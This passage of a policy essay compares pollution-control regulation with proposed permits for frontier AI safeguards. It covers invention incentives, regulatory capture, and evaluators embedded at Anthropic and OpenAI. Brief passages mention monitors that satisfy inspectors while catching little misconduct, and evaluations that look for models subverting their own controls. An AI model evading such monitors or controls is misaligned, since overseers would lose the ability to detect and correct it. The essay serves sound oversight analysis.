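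The form of the requirement affects which arrangement developers choose. In the hypothetical permit described earlier, the limit on biological-weapons breaches is a number. A developer could prove that it met a lower number without explaining how. It would keep its advantage and so have a reason to want a tougher limit. The condition on agents prescribes a procedure. The authority has to describe a better procedure in order to require it of everyone, which largely removes the inventor's advantage. The incentive to invent would be weakest for misalignment, the hazard that most needs new methods.

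Licensing could restore some of that incentive. In the numerical example, a fee of 2 a unit brings in 18 a year from each rival that needs 9 units. Two such licensees would pay 36, more than the 24 the inventor loses by giving up secret use. But a developer can charge for a method only if it can detect unlicensed use, which may be hard for a training technique that leaves no obvious trace in the finished model. The fee also gives the inventor a reason to oppose free alternatives. Lawmakers may want to limit the fee, as California Health & Safety Code's *Section 43635* (2019) does for some required car devices.

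Independent suppliers would be the best check on developers that hold back, as they were in California. But they would have few customers, all able to build their own versions, and would need those customers' permission to test a method on a frontier model. An investor who knew what happened to the four smog-device makers might reasonably stay away. Even a supplier that sold nothing could help the authority, because its method would show what was possible.

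Private incentives may be weakest for developing better evaluations. A new classifier can save its inventor money, but a test that finds more dangerous behaviour usually gives the developer more to fix. A developer would want the permitting authority to adopt such a test mainly if its own models did well on it and its rivals' did badly. An outside evaluator has no model to protect, but it gains from a better test only if somebody pays for it, and METR's work on Mythos 5.2 was unpaid.

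## What pollution rules did to invention

In theory, a tighter standard can either encourage or discourage inventors, depending on how easily rivals can copy their work and how the regulator responds. Researchers have studied what inventors produced in several industries after governments demanded cleaner technology.

Most of these researchers count patents, because each one has a technical description and a date they can compare with the timing of a law. But many patents are worthless, firms keep some inventions secret, and a count doesn't show whether the air got cleaner. Researchers also can't observe the 1970s without the Clean Air Act, so most of the studies compare the years before and after a rule, when fuel prices and public opinion were changing too.

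| Case | Diffusion | Improvement | Invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur scrubbers under US mandates | Large | Large, mostly in cost and reliability | Some, such as dry scrubbing |
| Sulphur scrubbers under trading | Smaller than vendors expected | Higher removal rates, for disputed reasons | Fewer patents than before |
| Nitrogen oxide controls on power plants | Large wherever limits were strict | Large | Mostly in the countries that acted first |
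| Car exhaust | Nearly universal | Large | Large: the three-way catalytic converter and computer-controlled engines |
| Vinyl chloride | Fast | Large | Modest |
| Chlorine | Mostly through closures | Not measured | None; the cleaner process already existed |
| Data protection in Europe | Fast for consent pop-ups | Unclear | Little evidence |

### Scrubbers under national rules

London power stations used scrubbers as early as 1926. In 1971, only three were operating at American power plants, although the federal government had funded research on sulphur pollution since 1955. National standards then created a market, and the number of American scrubber vendors rose from one to sixteen during the 1970s.

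In *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) reconstructed this history from patents, federal research budgets, conference papers, plant records and interviews with experts. They identified 2,681 American patents relevant to sulphur dioxide control. Inventors filed no more than four a year until the late 1960s, but at least 76 every year after 1970.

Patenting followed laws much more closely than public research spending. The timing of the main laws, plus a serious but failed attempt to pass one in 1987, accounted for 39% of the variation in this set of patents, while research spending accounted for 4%. In a smaller, more carefully filtered set, the timing of laws explained 64%, and research spending again explained almost nothing. Inventors also responded to laws they expected. Patenting peaked in 1988, when many people thought Congress was about to require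 scrubbers on old plants.

These percentages are probably too high. The researchers had to decide how long after each law inventors were likely to be responding to it, and such choices can make a model fit better than it should. They also built the larger set from a patent examiner's search routine from the late 1990s, which may have favoured methods that had succeeded by then.

The comparison also undervalues public research, which did more than generate patents. In 1972 the EPA paid for three prototype scrubbers at a power plant in Kentucky, and that test site was key to developing the design now used around the world. The agency's research spending peaked in 1975, when utilities were disputing in court that scrubbers worked, so the agency was trying to prove that they did. Without that research, the EPA might have had no standard to enforce.

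Deposits blocked early scrubbers so badly that workers sometimes had to clear them with jackhammers or dynamite. Utilities gradually learned to run them, partly by hiring chemical engineers and training specialist operators. Using records from 88 plants, Taylor and colleagues calculated that operating costs fell by 17% each time the total electricity generated with scrubbers doubled. The cost of building a standard scrubber halved in about twenty years, and by 1989 the best ones removed 95% of the sulphur dioxide. Most of this progress came before Congress replaced the mandate with emissions trading in 1990.

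The rules also influenced which methods inventors worked on. Washing coal before burning it removes less than 30% of the sulphur, which was not enough for new plants under the 1979 standard, and patents for coal cleaning fell steeply. Researchers turned to dry scrubbing, which can now remove 80 to 90%. Different kinds of organisation, such as utilities and vendors, also collaborated more. Such partnerships made up only 20% of the co-author links at the main scrubber conference before the late 1970s, but their share rose substantially in the 1980s.

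A regulator that had picked one method at the start could easily have chosen badly. In 1970 an expert panel considered 16 ways to remove sulphur from exhaust gas. At an EPA meeting on the subject in 1974, nobody presented work on ten of them, and seven of the 13 processes discussed had not been on the panel's list. The EPA had also urged utilities to inject limestone into their boilers, a method that became one of the expensive failures.

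### Why studies of the same scrubbers disagree

Other research on scrubbers has found much less progress. Bellas (1998), in *Empirical evidence of advances in scrubber technology*, used data on the design, performance and cost of scrubbers at American coal plants and found no significant advance in the technology, although individual scrubbers tended to become cheaper to run as they aged.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as progress. Bellas asked whether newer scrubbers were better than older ones after allowing for differences in design. Taylor and colleagues took construction costs from engineers' estimates for an identical plant, and their operating costs reflect what staff learned on the job. Bellas's finding about ageing scrubbers seems to reflect the same learning, which makes a technology cheaper without any new invention.

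Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, suggests two further reasons. Bellas's sample contained only scrubbers installed by 1992, before trading began. Bellas also used the passage of time as the measure of technological change, although patenting came in bursts. Popp instead estimated how much usable knowledge had accumulated by each year, giving patents more weight as their ideas spread and less as they became obsolete, and then tested whether that knowledge predicted the performance and cost of 180 scrubbers.

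Before 1990, new patents made scrubbers cheaper to run but barely increased the share of sulphur dioxide the scrubbers removed. Four years after it was granted, a typical patent saved each plant about $4,100 a year, out of average running costs of $3 million. There were about 70 new patents in a normal year, which together would cut a plant's running costs by over 9%.

Under trading, new patents also raised removal rates, because a plant that removed an extra ton could now sell its right to emit that ton. Popp's counts show that plants behaved differently under each rule.

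| Rule the plant faced | Scrubbers | Removed less than 90% | Removed exactly 90% | Removed more than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 limit on emissions | 80 | 55% | 29% | 16% |
| Mandate to remove 70 to 90% | 41 | 39% | 44% | 17% |
| Trading | 26 | 4% | 12% | 85% |

Under the mandate, most plants bought a scrubber that just met the requirement. Almost all the plants that removed less than 90% of the pollution burned low-sulphur coal and qualified for the easier limit. Raising removal from 90% to 95% halves the pollution that escapes.

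Popp's explanation for the higher removal rates is less certain than the rates themselves. The trading group has only 26 scrubbers, installed in seven different years, and all scrubbers from the same year get the same score for accumulated knowledge. Since the best scrubbers already removed 95% in 1989, many plants may have started ordering equipment that vendors could have sold them earlier. That would be diffusion of existing technology, which trading encouraged by paying plants for the extra tons they removed.

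Trading also made scrubbers less popular. Railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport, and plants achieved more than half of their 1995 reductions by changing fuel. Scrubber patents declined. According to Taylor and colleagues, the 1990 law also ended hopes of a large market for dry scrubbers, because burning low-sulphur coal at most plants and installing very effective wet scrubbers at a few was cheaper.

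Lange and Bellas's *Technological change for sulfur dioxide scrubbers under market-based regulation* (2005) found that scrubbers installed under the 1990 law were cheaper to buy and run than older ones, but costs seem to have dropped once and not kept falling. Their earlier paper, *The Secondary Benefits of Market-Based Environmental Regulation* (2004), points out that the law made two changes at once. Scrubbers had to compete with other ways of cutting emissions, but vendors could also sell them to old plants that the mandate had exempted.

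A single drop in cost could mean that vendors lowered their prices without improving their products. Scrubber makers tend to charge more when a plant has few alternatives, and the mandate had left new plants with hardly any. Competition in the electricity market may have done more to improve the technology. In *Impacts of Market-based Environmental and Generation Policy on Scrubber Electricity Usage* (2008), Bellas and Lange found that innovations in restructured electricity markets cut scrubbers' power use by 35 to 45%, while sulphur trading had no similar effect.

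Mandates still helped spread scrubbers after trading began. Frey (2008) found that plants were likely to install them if they faced strict state rules and expected low installation costs.

Together, the studies suggest that the mandate made scrubbers cheaper and more reliable but gave plants no reason to exceed the required removal rate. An AI permit that allowed 0.01 high-risk breaches per thousand queries could likewise lead developers to find cheaper ways to meet that limit without trying to lower the rate to 0.001.

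### Nitrogen oxides

An American company patented selective catalytic reduction in 1957, but Japanese firms made it practical for power plants after Japan set strict limits in the 1970s. West Germany's limits brought it to Europe in the 1980s. American coal plants began to install it in large numbers only around 2000, more than forty years after the patent, when federal rules finally required deep cuts.

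Yeh, Rubin and colleagues reviewed this regulatory history in *Technology Innovations and Experience Curves for Nitrogen Oxides Control Technologies* and found that innovation followed strict rules in all three countries. Patent records show that inventors responded to their own country's rules and not to foreign ones. American patenting rose when the United States tightened its limits, even though other countries had already developed good equipment. Regulatory pressure was by far the most important influence on whether American coal plants adopted the controls, while the mere availability of a better technology made little difference.

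Some of the late American patents probably adapted foreign designs to American boilers, so they may be improvements more than inventions. The national pattern may also be weaker for AI. A boiler maker in Ohio could ignore German limits if it sold only to American utilities, but the leading AI developers offer the same models in many countries, so a European permit could change how an American company trains its models.

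### The catalytic converter

In January 1969, the month the Justice Department sued the carmakers over smog controls, Charles Heinen, Chrysler's director of emission control, gave a paper titled "We've done the job—What's next?" He argued that car exhaust was less of a health problem than people claimed, and that further cuts would cost the country $10 billion and make cars use more fuel. Congress disagreed, and the Clean Air Act of 1970 required cuts of about 90% in the main exhaust pollutants by the mid-1970s, which no device on the market could achieve.

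*Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Johnson, 2016) describes how engineers responded to pollution rules. They had been burning fuel at higher temperatures to get rid of unburned hydrocarbons, but the heat produced more nitrogen oxides. At first they added separate devices, including one that fed exhaust back into a hot engine to cool the combustion. Catalytic converters, which use a catalyst to turn harmful gases into less harmful ones, were more promising. But lead in petrol ruined the catalyst, so the oil industry had to supply unleaded fuel. By 1981 the preferred device was the three-way converter, which treats carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides together.

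The carmakers missed the original deadlines. The 1970 law called for about 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile by the 1976 models. The EPA and Congress postponed that limit several times, and in 1977 Congress settled for 1 gram by 1981. No federal limit came close to the original one until the mid-1990s. Even under the weaker interim limits, most 1975 models had a catalytic converter. Between 1975 and 2004, the federal standard for nitrogen oxides fell from 3.1 grams per mile to 0.07, a cut of about 98%.

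The rules also led engineers to put computers in cars, which nobody had planned, because converters and fuel injection needed sensors and constant adjustment. Johnson says the computers also made cars more reliable.

Johnson's account is a history, so it cannot show exactly what carmakers would have done without the law. But individual buyers had little reason to pay for cleaner air that everyone would share, and the industry had publicly declared the work finished. In a statistical study of patenting in the American car industry, Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011) found that stricter federal rules brought more invention. Gerard and Lave (2005) emphasise that carmakers had to believe the EPA would enforce the standards.

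Technology-forcing does not always work so well. In 1990 California ordered carmakers to start selling zero-emission cars, but it had to scale the rule back when they could not produce suitable cars at a reasonable price.

Cars are the strongest example of invention in this record, but Congress set their emission limits to protect public health rather than basing them on the best available technique. A rule like BACT (best available control technology) could not have required a three-way converter in 1970, because the device was not yet available.

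### Vinyl chloride and chlorine

In January 1974 the chemical company B.F. Goodrich reported that several workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of a rare liver cancer. They had worked with vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, cut the permitted exposure from 500 parts per million to an average of 1. According to an industry study, the country could lose about two million jobs and at least $65 billion in production if plants had to close.

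Plants met the limit within a couple of years, and PVC production kept growing. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment later put the cost at between $228 million and $278 million, about a quarter of what OSHA's own consultant had predicted. Goodrich soon found a better way to strip leftover gas out of the plastic and licensed it to other producers. The recovered gas was also valuable because plants could use it to make more PVC.

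This case is a good reason to distrust industry forecasts of ruin. It is weaker evidence of invention, since much of the work was sealing leaks, automating reactor cleaning and improving a familiar process. Manufacturers could also measure the gas in the air, so they knew which changes worked.

Chlorine makers mostly did not switch their old plants to the cleaner technology available. Older plants used cells containing mercury or asbestos. The cleaner technology, the membrane cell, needs neither and uses less electricity. Snyder, Miller and Stavins (2003) followed about fifty American plants from 1976 to 2001 and found that regulation had no significant effect on whether a plant adopted membrane cells. Regulation did make plants more likely to close, partly because rules on products such as ozone-damaging chemicals and bleached paper reduced the demand for chlorine. Membrane cells gained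 a larger share of the industry as the old plants closed.

The study covered so few plants that it could have missed a modest effect on adoption. But it shows why a rising average can mislead. If an AI permit drove two careless developers out of the market, the average quality of safeguards would rise even if no remaining developer improved its own. The public might still be safer, but alignment research would not have advanced.

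### Europe's evidence on best available techniques

European regulators have the longest experience with rules that set best available techniques for whole industries, but they have measured pollution much more thoroughly than invention. The European Commission's 2020 evaluation of the industrial emissions directive credited it with substantial reductions in air pollution. The Commission's 2022 proposal to revise the directive listed weak support for innovative techniques among the problems to fix.

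In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Best Available Techniques Policies* (2019), the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, examined how governments judge such policies. Emissions data are often incomplete, and even where they are good, emissions may have fallen because a plant closed, a fuel changed or some other law took effect. This makes it hard to tell whether a particular technique rule made the air cleaner, and harder still to tell whether it led to an invention.

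The European record is therefore reasonable evidence that such rules spread good practice, but it provides little evidence on whether they produce new methods. An AI authority could avoid this gap in the evidence by recording, starting with its first permit, which safeguards each developer was already using and how well they worked.

### The Porter hypothesis

In 1991 Michael Porter, a Harvard business professor, argued that strict, well-designed environmental standards could spur enough innovation to make companies more competitive. Economists now separate his claim into a weak version, in which regulation leads to more innovation, and a strong version, in which the innovation more than covers the cost of complying. Only the weak version has to be true for a permit meant to advance alignment research to work.

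Early statistical tests disagreed about whether an industry's spending on pollution control is linked to its patents. Taylor and colleagues report that Jaffe and Palmer (1997) found no correlation, while Lanjouw and Mody (1996) found that spending and patents moved together with a lag of about two years. Both studies had data problems. Jaffe and Palmer counted the regulated industries' own patents, although outside suppliers do much of the inventing. Lanjouw and Mody's patent categories missed almost 94% of the sulphur patents that Taylor and colleagues found with a keyword search.

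Case studies have been more favourable. Ashford, Ayers and Stone (1985) reviewed ten regulations and concluded that fairly strict rules seemed necessary for more ambitious innovation. They also thought that some uncertainty helped, because too little would encourage firms to do only the minimum, though too much could stop innovation. But researchers tend to choose dramatic cases, so case studies probably make regulation look more productive than it usually is.

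Later reviews mostly support the weak version. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec et al., 2013) found fairly clear evidence that regulation leads to innovation, but mixed evidence on whether it makes firms more competitive. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) concluded that environmental rules encourage clean technology, but that the benefits do not seem large enough to outweigh the costs to the regulated firms. Developers are therefore probably right that a permit would cost them money, even if it also produced better safeguards.

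### A comparison from software

Software is a closer comparison for AI than machines that clean exhaust. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, requires companies to design data protection into their systems, taking account of the "state of the art" and the cost. This is close to a best-available-technique rule, although companies need no permit.

Hils, Woods and Böhme (2020) found that websites' use of consent managers, the services behind most cookie pop-ups, doubled in the year to June 2019 and doubled again in the following year. There is much less evidence that the law advanced deeper privacy techniques, such as ways of analysing data without revealing it.

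The law may also have reduced other kinds of innovation. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen and colleagues (2022) studied about four million apps in Google's store and estimated that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new ones fell by half. This shows that a rule can affect who enters a software market as well as what they build. It doesn't measure lost privacy technology, because some of the lost apps may have been intrusive or hardly used.

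An inspector can easily see a consent pop-up but will find it hard to measure how well a company protects people's data. An AI permit could go wrong in the same way if developers responded with monitors and reports that satisfied an examiner but caught little misconduct.

### Whether AI developers would respond in the same way

In the most successful cases, engineers could measure what the rule required, such as sulphur in a chimney, grams of exhaust per mile or vinyl chloride in factory air. Anyone who doubted their results could measure it too. AI developers can measure how well their safeguards against biological weapons withstand attacks, but they can't yet measure misalignment in this way.

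Engineers also knew before 1970 that limestone absorbs sulphur dioxide and that catalysts can change exhaust gases, so they had a reasonable idea of where to look. The rules gave them a reason to make these reactions work reliably at full scale, which was difficult but mostly an engineering problem. AI developers are in a similar position with classifiers and monitors, but they may still lack the equivalent of the basic chemistry for giving a model the right goals. None of the cases is an example of a permit producing that kind of basic knowledge.

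Public research might help more there. The AI counterpart to the prototype scrubbers in Kentucky would be a government test site where university groups and small companies could try safeguards on frontier models. Outside inventors would get the access they now need from developers, and the authority could see which methods work.

Inventors also needed to believe that the market would last. The prospect of a law produced a burst of scrubber patents in 1988, but the law passed in 1990 left makers of dry scrubbers with few customers. The EPA recently repealed its carbon capture standards after 28 months. After that repeal, AI developers may wait to see whether a permit requirement survives an election before they invest much in meeting it. But a new safeguard could pay for itself much sooner than a new scrubber, because developers release models so often.

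The greatest difference may be that AI developers have a commercial reason to invest without a rule. A good scrubber doesn't attract electricity customers, so there was almost no private invention in scrubbers until the government created a market for them. Customers do want AI models that follow instructions and don't delete their files, and developers already spend heavily on building such models. Without a permit requiring it, Anthropic cut the running cost of its classifiers far faster than scrubber costs fell under national rules.

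A permit would therefore add less to research that already has paying customers. It could add more where the people at risk are not the customers, as with biological weapons or an AI agent that attacks outsiders. Pollution rules also worked best in that situation, but only after someone had found a way to measure the harm.

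## How industry shapes what counts as best

A permit authority has to know how well each control works and what it costs, and the companies it regulates usually hold most of that information. At the Red Dog mine, the operator estimated that catalytic reduction would cost more than twice what Alaska calculated from the operator's own data. Alaska caught the difference because it had the data and staff who could check them, but not every agency has both. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Clean Coal/ Dirty Air/ Trading Filth (A)* (2011) recounts that before 1970, environmentalists complained that the typical state agency was badly understaffed and lacked expertise.

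Companies also talk to regulators much more than anyone else does. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) studied about 90 of the EPA's standards for toxic air pollutants. They found that before the agency published a proposal, industry had on average more than a hundred times as many informal contacts with it as public interest groups did. These contacts aren't necessarily improper, because officials need to talk to people who run furnaces to write sensible rules for them. But officials hear industry's account of what is feasible long before they hear any other.

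Regulatory capture occurs when a rule or regulator comes to favor the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Under a technique permit, companies could do this by influencing which technique the authority chooses, supplying the evidence, or supporting requirements that their competitors can't meet.

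### The 1979 scrubber rule

Companies in different industries rarely all want the same thing. In the mid-1970s, the utility executive Donald Cook publicly fought the EPA's push for scrubbers. *Tall Stacks Versus Scrubbers*, a legal article from the time, describes a $3.5 million publicity campaign that failed to discredit the technology. A few years later, eastern coal producers wanted the government to require scrubbers almost everywhere.

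Their reason was the sulphur in their coal. The EPA's 1971 standard let new power plants emit 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat. Plants that burned low-sulphur western coal could often meet that limit without a scrubber, so utilities had a good reason to buy that coal. In 1977 Congress told the EPA to require new plants to cut their emissions by a percentage as well. The agency's 1979 rule set the cut at 70 to 90%, which in effect required a scrubber at every new coal plant.

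Suppose a plant burning western coal would emit 0.8 pounds without controls, and a plant burning eastern coal would emit 7 pounds. Under the 1971 standard, the western plant needed no scrubber. Under the 1979 rule, it had to remove 70%, or 0.56 pounds, while the eastern plant had to remove 90%, or 6.3 pounds. The western plant still emitted less, but its scrubber removed less than a tenth as much pollution as the eastern plant's, and western coal lost much of its price advantage.

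Ackerman and Hassler (1981) gave the best-known explanation in *Clean coal/dirty air*, and in their subtitle they called the result "a multibillion-dollar bail-out for high-sulfur coal producers". In their account, eastern coal interests and environmental groups formed a coalition for full scrubbing, and the EPA passed over cheaper methods such as washing coal before burning it. While the rule was pending, *Resources*, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, had similarly reported that cheaper alternatives would cut emissions by about as much by 1995, but that environmentalists would welcome an obstacle to western mining. Crandall, an economist at the Brookings Institution, argued that the coalition also included the declining industrial regions of the Northeast and Midwest, which wanted protection from the growing West.

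Smith and Randle, an EPA official and a former colleague writing in a private capacity, disputed this account in a reply to Ackerman and Hassler. They noted that environmentalists had challenged the 1979 standard in court as too lax. The easier requirement for low-sulphur coal also helped western mines, and an agency that simply served eastern ones would probably not have allowed it.

Eastern producers may have had more influence over the ceiling on emissions. In *Sierra Club v. Costle*, the Environmental Defense Fund argued that the EPA had been leaning towards 0.55 pounds, a limit the eastern plant in the example would have failed even with its scrubber. The agency kept 1.2 pounds after late meetings with coal producers and Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia. The court found enough evidence to uphold the ceiling and held that a senator may press an agency on the merits of a rule.

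Congress ended the protection in 1990 by dropping the percentage requirement, and by the end of that decade western mines were producing more coal than eastern ones.

The main winners supplied fuel to the regulated companies and did not need a permit. An AI authority should therefore watch for lobbying by suppliers as well as developers. A rule that required classifiers between the user and the model would suit companies that host their own models and the cloud firms that rent them servers. It would hurt developers that let users download their models. The rule might still be right, since scrubbers did make western plants cleaner, but some supporters would have commercial reasons for wanting it.

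### How Europe writes its reference documents

A European Commission bureau in Seville produces the European Union's reference documents on best available techniques. For each industry, the bureau assembles a technical working group from governments, companies, environmental groups and the Commission itself. The group decides what to examine, and plants fill in questionnaires about their emissions and equipment. The bureau then writes a draft, collects comments and holds a final meeting to settle the conclusions. It looks for consensus instead of holding a vote, and records a dissent as a "split view" if the dissenters can support it with evidence.

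*Smoke & Mirrors* (Myllyvirta, 2015), a study for Greenpeace, examined the group revising the document for large combustion plants, which include coal-fired power stations. DeSmog's *EU Allowing Coal Lobbyists to ‘Set Their Own Air Pollution Standards’* reports its finding that 183 of the group's 352 members (52%) worked for the energy companies concerned or for lobby groups representing them. Seven governments, including those of Poland, Germany and the UK, submitted the vast majority of the comments seeking weaker limits.

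Some of the industry members sat in government delegations. Five of the UK's nine representatives came from large polluters. Unearthed's *Energy Files* lists the power companies EDF, E.ON and RWE among the employers of the UK working group's members. It also quotes ministry minutes, obtained through a freedom of information request, in which industry representatives worried about the "significant implications for UK plants".

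Corporate Europe Observatory's *Industry-dominated advice ensures Commission plans on coal weaker than China's* (2015) blamed industry's influence for the weakness of the draft limits. It also said that the Commission had overturned the European Parliament's attempts to reduce industry's dominance of advisory groups.

The Commission can reply that the directive obliges it to exchange information with industry, that headcount matters little in a group that doesn't vote, and that national governments choose their own delegates and approve the final conclusions. This is a fair answer to the 52% figure, but it is less convincing about the delegations, because a ministry that sends power company staff to give its technical opinion has no independent opinion to compare with the industry's.

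The evidence rule probably matters more than the headcount. A power company that wants a looser limit can produce years of readings from its own plants, while an environmental group that wants a tighter one has to find a plant that already meets it and then get its data.

Academic studies support parts of both positions. Lange (2008) studied how officials and companies settled on techniques under an earlier directive, and argues that political and economic choices are part of work that looks purely technical. Koutalakis, Buzogány and Börzel (2010) examined the same period, when the documents were only guidance, and concluded that this soft regulation was not enough. The 2010 directive made the conclusions binding, which gave companies more reason to fight over them.

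The final vote on large combustion plants, in April 2017, is evidence against the strongest version of Greenpeace's claim. The conclusions passed over the objections of Poland, Germany and several other governments with large coal industries, so the coal companies had not written a document that their own governments were happy to accept. The conclusions could still have been stricter without the companies' involvement, but nobody can say by how much.

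### Standards that keep competitors out

A company may also want a strict rule because of how it affects other companies. Buchanan and Tullock (1975) explained why polluters might prefer direct limits on pollution over a charge for it. In a simplified version of their argument, ten firms each make 10 units of a product at a cost of 10 and sell them for 10, so none makes a profit. Pollution rises with output, and a regulator wants to cut pollution by a fifth.

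If the authority limits each firm to 8 units, scarcity pushes the price up to, say, 12, and each firm earns 16. If it charges 2 a unit instead, output and price end up the same, but the government collects the 160 that the firms would have shared. The limit works like a legal cartel, and it lasts only if newcomers can't enter and bring the price back down.

Maloney and McCormick (1982) looked for this effect in share prices. They reported that textile companies' shares rose when the US government tightened its limits on cotton dust, and that shares in owners of existing metal smelters rose when a court decision made new smelters harder to build. Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986) re-examined the cotton dust case and did not find the gain. The smelter result fits the theory better anyway, because the court decision directly restricted new competitors.

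An AI permit wouldn't cap output, so it would produce this kind of profit mainly by delaying or discouraging new developers. If an application cost $20 million to prepare, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, but 10% for one that brings in $200 million. A spending threshold like the one in ARI's blueprint would exempt the smallest developers but not a serious challenger to the leaders.

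Opponents of AI rules have already made this accusation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Anthropic (2026) reported giving a total of $40 million to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards, on condition that the money not be used to influence elections. But other incumbents have funded the opposite side. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund a large political committee that opposes strict state laws on AI. If permits would obviously protect the leading companies' profits, those companies would probably agree about them.

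### Lobbying over the European code and standards

The European Commission appointed independent experts, mostly academics, to chair the drafting of its AI code of practice. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society could comment on successive drafts. Developers of general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained in 2025 that these workshops gave developers privileged access, and that other participants were often limited to brief remarks and votes on which questions to ask.

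The chairs needed information that the developers had, and separate meetings were an efficient way to get it. The critics have better evidence in the text, since one draft moved some dangers, such as large-scale discrimination, to a list that companies could treat as optional. Lobbying may explain the change, or the chairs may have decided to concentrate on catastrophes. The final version still included more commitments than some developers would accept. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

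Companies have more room to influence the technical standards that CEN and Cenelec are writing for "high-risk" systems than they do in Seville, where officials write the draft and companies comment on it. The members of a standards committee write the draft themselves, and their employers usually pay for their time. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of the AI committee in early 2025 and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. The corporate share is close to Greenpeace's figure for coal. The Commission can refuse to recognise the finished standard, but after years of delay it would be under pressure to accept it.

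### Who pays the evaluators

An authority that distrusts developers' evidence could turn to outside evaluators, who need money and access to models. METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, relies on donations from foundations and individuals. It also receives funding from the UK's AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts significant free use of the companies' models. Donors can evidently support an evaluator of this size, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026.

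Epoch AI, a research group that tests models and forecasts progress, lists $22.7 million in funding from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. OpenAI also paid for the group's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and had access to most of the problems, but outsiders learned this only after OpenAI had announced an impressive score on it. Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused the problems, but the score was harder to trust than it would have been if someone else had paid for the benchmark.

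An evaluator that refuses a developer's money can still depend on the developer's goodwill. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of METR's staff, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR.

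Some of these ties are hard to avoid. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, explains that METR has to compete with AI developers to hire people who can judge the developers' safety arguments. The people best able to judge an AI safety technique are mostly its inventors, their friends and their former colleagues.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 both companies began to let evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes, though it can require redactions.

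The first large report tested these terms. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent more than eleven weeks at the company, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

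Access revealed things the public would not have known. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

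METR also disagreed openly with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. After an earlier review, in May, METR expected Anthropic to change the public version of another report. This is some evidence against Gyges's view that the arrangement cannot work as a check.

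A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December to supply the unredacted report. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off.

OpenAI's terms are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert their own controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers six weeks of work on OpenAI's alignment tests and says the group's access is not comparable to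 an employee's.

| Team and host | Access | What the developer can keep back | What the team can disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like | Non-public information, by redaction | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Scoped, for four months | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; employees' statements that OpenAI won't formally confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions |
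| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | Non-public information, and all results on models that only OpenAI uses | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how the restrictions affected its conclusions |

The restriction on internal models matters most for a permit. A developer could use a model in its own research for months before releasing it, and the public would learn nothing from Transluce about how it behaved. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends.

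Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the terms fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work because it mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire had reportedly declined to sell itself to OpenAI for over $5 billion. That suggests it values its independence, but an authority would still want to know when an evaluator's largest potential buyer is the company it evaluates.

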